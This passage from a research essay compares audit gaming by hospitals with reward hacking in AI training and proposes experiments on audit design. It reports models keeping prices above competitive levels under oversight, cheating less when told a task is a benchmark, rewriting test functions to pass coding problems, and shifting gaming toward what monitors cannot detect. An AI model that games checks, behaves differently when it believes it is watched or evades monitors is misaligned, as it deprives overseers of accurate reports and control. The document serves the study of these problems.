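Models do not all react to oversight in the same way. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, had three models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. A power to veto prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under every kind of oversight tested.

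Another response is to hide which tasks are tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* argues that an AI system that cannot tell a test from real work may either reveal bad intentions during tests or behave well throughout. This argument does not apply to a model that can recognise tests, which might behave well only during them. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less in one environment when told that it was part of a benchmark.

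### What trainers can do and payers cannot

Trainers can rerun the same task under different audit rules. Li and colleagues compared runs that started from the same saved copy of a model and received the same problems at every step, while Shi had to look for similar hospitals on opposite sides of a regional border. A trainer can also discard a model that has learned to hack and return to an earlier copy, but a payer cannot restore a hospital to its earlier state, and closing it could harm patients.

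Hospitals write their own charts, but an AI agent does not write the main evidence about its work, because the trainer's software can record every command the agent runs. Trainers may lose some of this advantage. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), warns that AI systems may become harder to audit, for example if they store memories in a form that people cannot read.

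Trainers can also commit to an audit rate by writing it into the code. Agarwal and colleagues' model shows why this matters. Suppose that cheating earns an agent 1 unit and detection carries a penalty of 4. The agent gains nothing on average from cheating when the auditor checks 25 percent of its work. If the penalty rises to 8, checking 12.5 percent has the same effect. An auditor who pays for each check and has not committed to a rate will then check less, and once both have adjusted, the agent will cheat as often as before.

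A trainer who keeps the audit rate fixed avoids this result. Medicare, by contrast, paused its recovery audits after hospitals complained. Agarwal and colleagues tried another solution, using a controller that keeps changing the rewards of both the agent and the auditor. With a small programming model, this method reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternatives they tried.

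Being able to inspect the check gives AI trainers less of an advantage than it seems. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* proposes comparing each quality's reward with its true value to predict, before training, which qualities a model will exaggerate. Wang and colleagues' results support the idea. Before training, their weak check already scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, and training against it later produced such details. But Medicare's price list is also public, and neither a payer nor a trainer can list qualities that nobody has thought of.

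An AI agent in training also adapts much faster than a hospital. One of Wang and colleagues' training runs produced about 307,000 scored responses, while hospitals can wait years for an auditor's verdict. The inspector general's findings on payments from 2020, for example, came out in 2026. But a hospital can plan a new way of coding, whereas an agent must produce a hack before training can reinforce it.

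### Extrapolation and inverse-probability weighting

Medicare's extrapolation from audits uses the same estimator as inverse-probability weighting in training. Both weight each audited item by one divided by its chance of selection. Insurers challenged Medicare's extrapolation in court, disputing what counts as an error and how CMS had adopted its rule. An AI agent cannot appeal its penalties, so the difficulty in training is noise in the estimate.

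Noise in the estimate does more damage in training because the trainer uses the estimate immediately. A payer calculates one total from the whole sample and can protect an honest insurer by claiming only the amount at the low end of the confidence interval. A trainer makes a new estimate from a small batch at every step, and each estimate changes the model that writes the next batch. Weighted penalties suppressed hacking in Li and colleagues' arithmetic game but also reduced accuracy.

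The estimator works better when the trainer only wants to measure a finished model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) combines an automatic score for every run with human checks of a random sample. Let m be the success rate that the automatic score predicts for a run, Y the true result (1 or 0), R a marker that equals 1 if a person checked the run, and φ the chance of a check. The estimate is the average over all runs of

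m + R(Y − m)/φ

Suppose the predicted chance of success averages 80 percent over 1,000 runs. People check 100 of those runs at random. The predictions for these 100 also average 80 percent, but only 65 percent succeeded, so the evaluator lowers the overall estimate by 15 points, to 65 percent. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the evaluator knows each run's chance of being checked. Good predictions make it more precise. CMS could use the same method by predicting each member's overpayment from claims and correcting the predictions with chart reviews.

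### Lessons with good support

Training experiments and proofs support the lesson from health care that more data from the same check does not expose inflation. Moya and colleagues proved this for a check that accepts all correct work, and Lang and colleagues' software example shows that it can also hold for human feedback. A common safeguard, limiting how far training may move a model from its starting point, does not expose inflation either, because it adds no information about whether the work is correct.

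Researchers could find manipulation in the paid records of German birth weights and New Zealand waiting times because they knew what honest records should look like. Honest birth weights, for example, do not cluster just below a payment threshold. Wang and colleagues borrowed this method from tax economics and looked for an excess of responses just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit. They found 3.7 percent more than expected, compared with 0.1 percent more under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance.

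In AI training, as in health care, a record is a poor standard if the party being rewarded writes it. Nursing homes left many serious falls out of their own records, and Qwen3-4B hacked LeetCode problems only when Wong and colleagues let it replace the test function.

An agent can still write useful tests if something other than the agent grades them. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent gets credit when its test detects a wrong version of a program. Rewarding only detection could encourage tests that also reject correct programs, and the paper also tries a rule that removes credit when a test rejects a correct alternative. Similarly, a payer could accept a hospital's infection counts if it regularly tested whether the hospital's staff recognised known cases.

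### Lessons with partial support

Detection without a penalty had a weak effect in the laboratory and in most of the relevant training experiments. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, auditing 5 percent of responses raised the share of wins by 1.4 percentage points without a fine and by about 4 with one. When Li and colleagues used weighted audits in the arithmetic game but treated a caught hack as an ordinary failure, hacking ended at 15 percent instead of below 1 percent.

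The evidence is not yet strong, because the results of full audits without the extra penalty varied widely in LeetCode, where a correct program could also replace the test function. A better test would run full audits in Countdown-Code, where a solution that changes the target cannot also be correct. It would compare giving caught hacks the failure reward with giving them the extra penalty, using several random seeds and several hundred training steps. If hacking disappeared under both rewards, the extra penalty would matter only when the same habit appears in both hacks and correct work.

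The lesson that gaming shifts to what an audit cannot detect also has partial support. The students who recorded birth weights switched to undetectable lies, and other researchers have seen a similar shift when training models against monitors. Li and colleagues could not test for this shift because their strong check caught almost every hack.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest a limit to the comparison with health care. Their weak checks did not detect when a model agreed with a user's mistake, but they did not reward agreement either, and this behaviour did not increase in training. A model may therefore learn to exploit a gap in the checks only if doing so earns more reward than the alternatives. A hospital, by contrast, could work out in advance which misreport pays best.

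The access-rule task from Arunkumar and colleagues would suit a direct test, because a program can calculate the true score of every explanation. The trainer could add two ways to inflate the reward, only one of which the audit can detect, and audit 0, 10 or 75 percent of responses in separate runs, as in parts of the birth-weight experiment. If the lesson from health care carries over, the undetectable method should become more common as audits increase. Some runs could start with a model that already uses that method and others with a model that never does, to show how much the shift depends on the model discovering it by chance.

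Targeted audits worked better than random ones in both of Li and colleagues' environments, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two improved the answers by about the same amount per audit. Wang and colleagues targeted responses for which two reward models' scores differed by more than a fixed amount.

The results probably differ because of what each trainer was looking for. A LeetCode hack is a distinct act that training reinforces most when few other responses pass. Much of the inflation in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from small changes in length, layout and tone across many responses, so the choice of which responses to check mattered less. Medicare, by contrast, targets its chart reviews to recover more money from each one.

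A fair comparison would test four rules for choosing where to use strong checks, on the same task and with the same number of strong checks: start where the fewest responses were accepted, start where two weak checks disagree most, choose at random, or use a mixture that reserves 10 percent of checks for random selection. The trainer would repeat the comparison on one task with a few distinct hacks and on another with widespread small exaggerations. Runs much longer than Li and colleagues' 40 steps would show whether policies learn to avoid the checks when the rule is predictable.

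### A lesson without support in training

Announcing an audit can deter hospitals before the audit catches anyone, but no experiment described here shows this effect in AI agents during training. The closest evidence comes from models that were already trained and responded to a warning or a table of payoffs in the prompt. Their weights did not change.

To test for such an effect, a trainer could tell a model about the audit in only half of its prompts, while auditing both halves at the same rate. If the model hacked at different rates in the two halves before any hack was caught, the difference would come from the notice alone. If the difference grew later, that would show that the model had learned to associate the notice with audits, even though audits are equally likely without it. The trainer could then remove the notice to see whether honest behaviour lasts.
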